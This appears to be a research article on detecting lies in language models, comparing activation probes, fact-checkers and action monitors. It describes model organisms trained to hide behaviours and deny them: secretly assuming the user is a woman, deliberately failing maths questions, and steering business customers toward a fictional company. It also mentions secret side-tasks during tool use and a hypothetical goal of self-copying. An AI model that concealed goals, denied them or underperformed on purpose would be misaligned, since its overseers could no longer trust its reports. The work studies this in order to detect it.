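Training a model to lie about something specific gives researchers more control. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the belief they were supposed to contradict. A model finetuned to deny a habit may only have learned which words to produce. Earlier researchers had trained one of these models to secretly assume that every user is a woman, but it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on new questions where gender mattered indirectly.

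Llama 3.3 70B, which many organisms use as a base, also gives unreliable answers about itself. Before any such training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues therefore made 13 new organisms from these Qwen models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The process had several steps:

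1. They wrote a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour, such as deliberately failing maths questions in English, and told the model to deny it when asked.
2. Claude wrote about 2,000 questions, some meant to bring out the behaviour and others meant to mark its limits.
3. The original model answered them with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections.
4. They trained the model on the corrected reasoning and answers without the system prompt.
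5. For the tests, they discarded any reply unless the reasoning clearly showed the belief.

The belief also affected other tasks. When a user wanted a sentence about a trip to the bakery translated into French, a model that assumed the user was a woman chose the feminine "allée". The gender organisms acted on their assumption in 60% of new cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new maths questions.

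They compared their own "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the model's activation when it answers that question, with the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and with a classifier that uses the model's yes-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. The balanced accuracies in the table are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
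|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the first probe still ranks a lie above an honest answer three times in four (an AUROC of 0.75), so it is more useful than the fall in its balanced accuracy suggests. Its threshold was set on ordinary replies and was in the wrong place for trained lies.

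Finetuning wasn't the only cause of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had balanced accuracies of about 0.5. These detectors seem to detect this kind of lie poorly whether it comes from finetuning or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so finetuning is the more likely reason for its decline on the trained models.

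Checking beliefs is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must find out what it believes despite what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method has caught. Cooney and colleagues kept lies that were evident in the model's written reasoning, which favours detectors that read that reasoning. One such detector, a language model, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

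Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals 60 of them in its reasoning. A detector catches 90% of the revealed lies and 10% of the others. Researchers who keep only the revealed lies will report a detection rate of 90%, but over all the lies it is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The same selection could also make an activation probe look more accurate than it is, if lies that a model spells out in its reasoning are easier to detect from its activations.

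### The same denial from different models

Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with the same kind of organism. They wanted to detect "knowing falsehoods", their term for lies under the definition that leaves out intent. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model asserts it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model has trained successfully on data that require it to believe the fact.

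Their training set, FIBS, uses falsehoods that anyone can identify from the conversation, such as a model misreporting the result of a tool it has just used. It has 163,016 examples of 28 types, and a different model wrote nearly all of them. A probe could fit these labels by tracking the model's belief, the facts, or just disagreement with the earlier text. But the researchers also tested the probes on model organisms whose lies don't contradict anything in the conversation.

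The researchers asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. They kept only the denials, which were lies when the organism had the goal and honest when it didn't. Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, and the researchers trained the other themselves. Their "axial" probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. In one comparison, two organisms denied the same goal, which only one of them had, and the researchers left out the reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

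The two organisms have different weights, so traces of their finetuning may have helped in that comparison. Comparing denials from a single organism avoids this problem, but those denials concern different goals, and training presented only one of them as the organism's own.

The gender organisms' lies may be true. If nothing in the conversation reveals the user's gender, "I don't have any information about your gender" is accurate, even though the model believes it knows. An honest denial of some behaviour that the organism lacks is also accurate. A probe that reads the facts should therefore be unable to tell the two apart and score about 0.5, but the axial probe scored 0.81 and 0.83. This is some evidence that it reads what the model believes, or at least something that the training changed along with the belief.

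The organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves gives similar evidence. If the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free users, it behaves like the original model. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the lies to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial to free users. The model still has the trained habit when it talks to a free user, so a probe that read the facts about the model should have flagged the denials to both groups. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users believes it has no hidden goal. The probe might instead detect whether the trained behaviour is active.

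The probe did worst on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation. Their explanation is plausible, and they checked it with another method for interpreting activations. But if researchers revise the belief label whenever a probe fails, they can't find out whether the probe is wrong.

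The probe may also have succeeded without relying much on hidden information. A baseline that used only the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The models denied their goals, but they were noticeably more inclined to answer "No" to this question after a false denial than after a true one.

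### Detectors that are useful without reading belief

For many purposes, a detector doesn't have to read belief. In the example of 1,000 answers, the probe that reads the facts flags 60 errors along with its 30 lies, and a user who wants correct answers can use both. The probe also helps someone who is only looking for lies. Four per cent of all the answers are lies, compared with a third of the flagged ones, so checking the flagged answers first finds lies about eight times as fast as checking at random.

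EleutherAI relied on fact-checking in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, although the contest defined lies by what the models believed. A small language model answered each question from its own knowledge, then listed the claims in the tested model's reply and judged whether any were false or misleading. This method had an average AUROC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data. Adding information from inside the tested model raised the average only to 0.945. The researchers suspect that fact-checking worked so well because most of the lies were about general knowledge.

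A detector can also look for harmful actions directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied their probes to models that used software tools while secretly pursuing a second task. Another model labelled each step by whether it served the secret task, so the labels didn't depend on what the probed model believed. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments, and the best monitor that read only the model's actions had 0.977. With the largest Qwen model and a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, one type of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

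Cooney and colleagues use the term "weak hope" for the idea that lie detectors can help an audit even if they only pick up something that tends to accompany lying. They add that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it. Even a perfect lie detector would then miss the goal, because the model would sincerely deny having it.

Fact-checking works only if the checker knows the answer. A weaker model can't check the claims of a much stronger one, and nobody can look up whether a model has a hidden goal. Knowing what a model believes may also help predict what it will do next. As Cooney and colleagues note, a single harmful action may be a mistake that won't recur, but a model that knowingly pursues a harmful goal is likely to try again.

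Their "strong hope" is a detector that could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to copy itself elsewhere". They consider this far out of reach. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, their best detector that didn't read its reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, and that was on prompted lies about questions the model could answer correctly.
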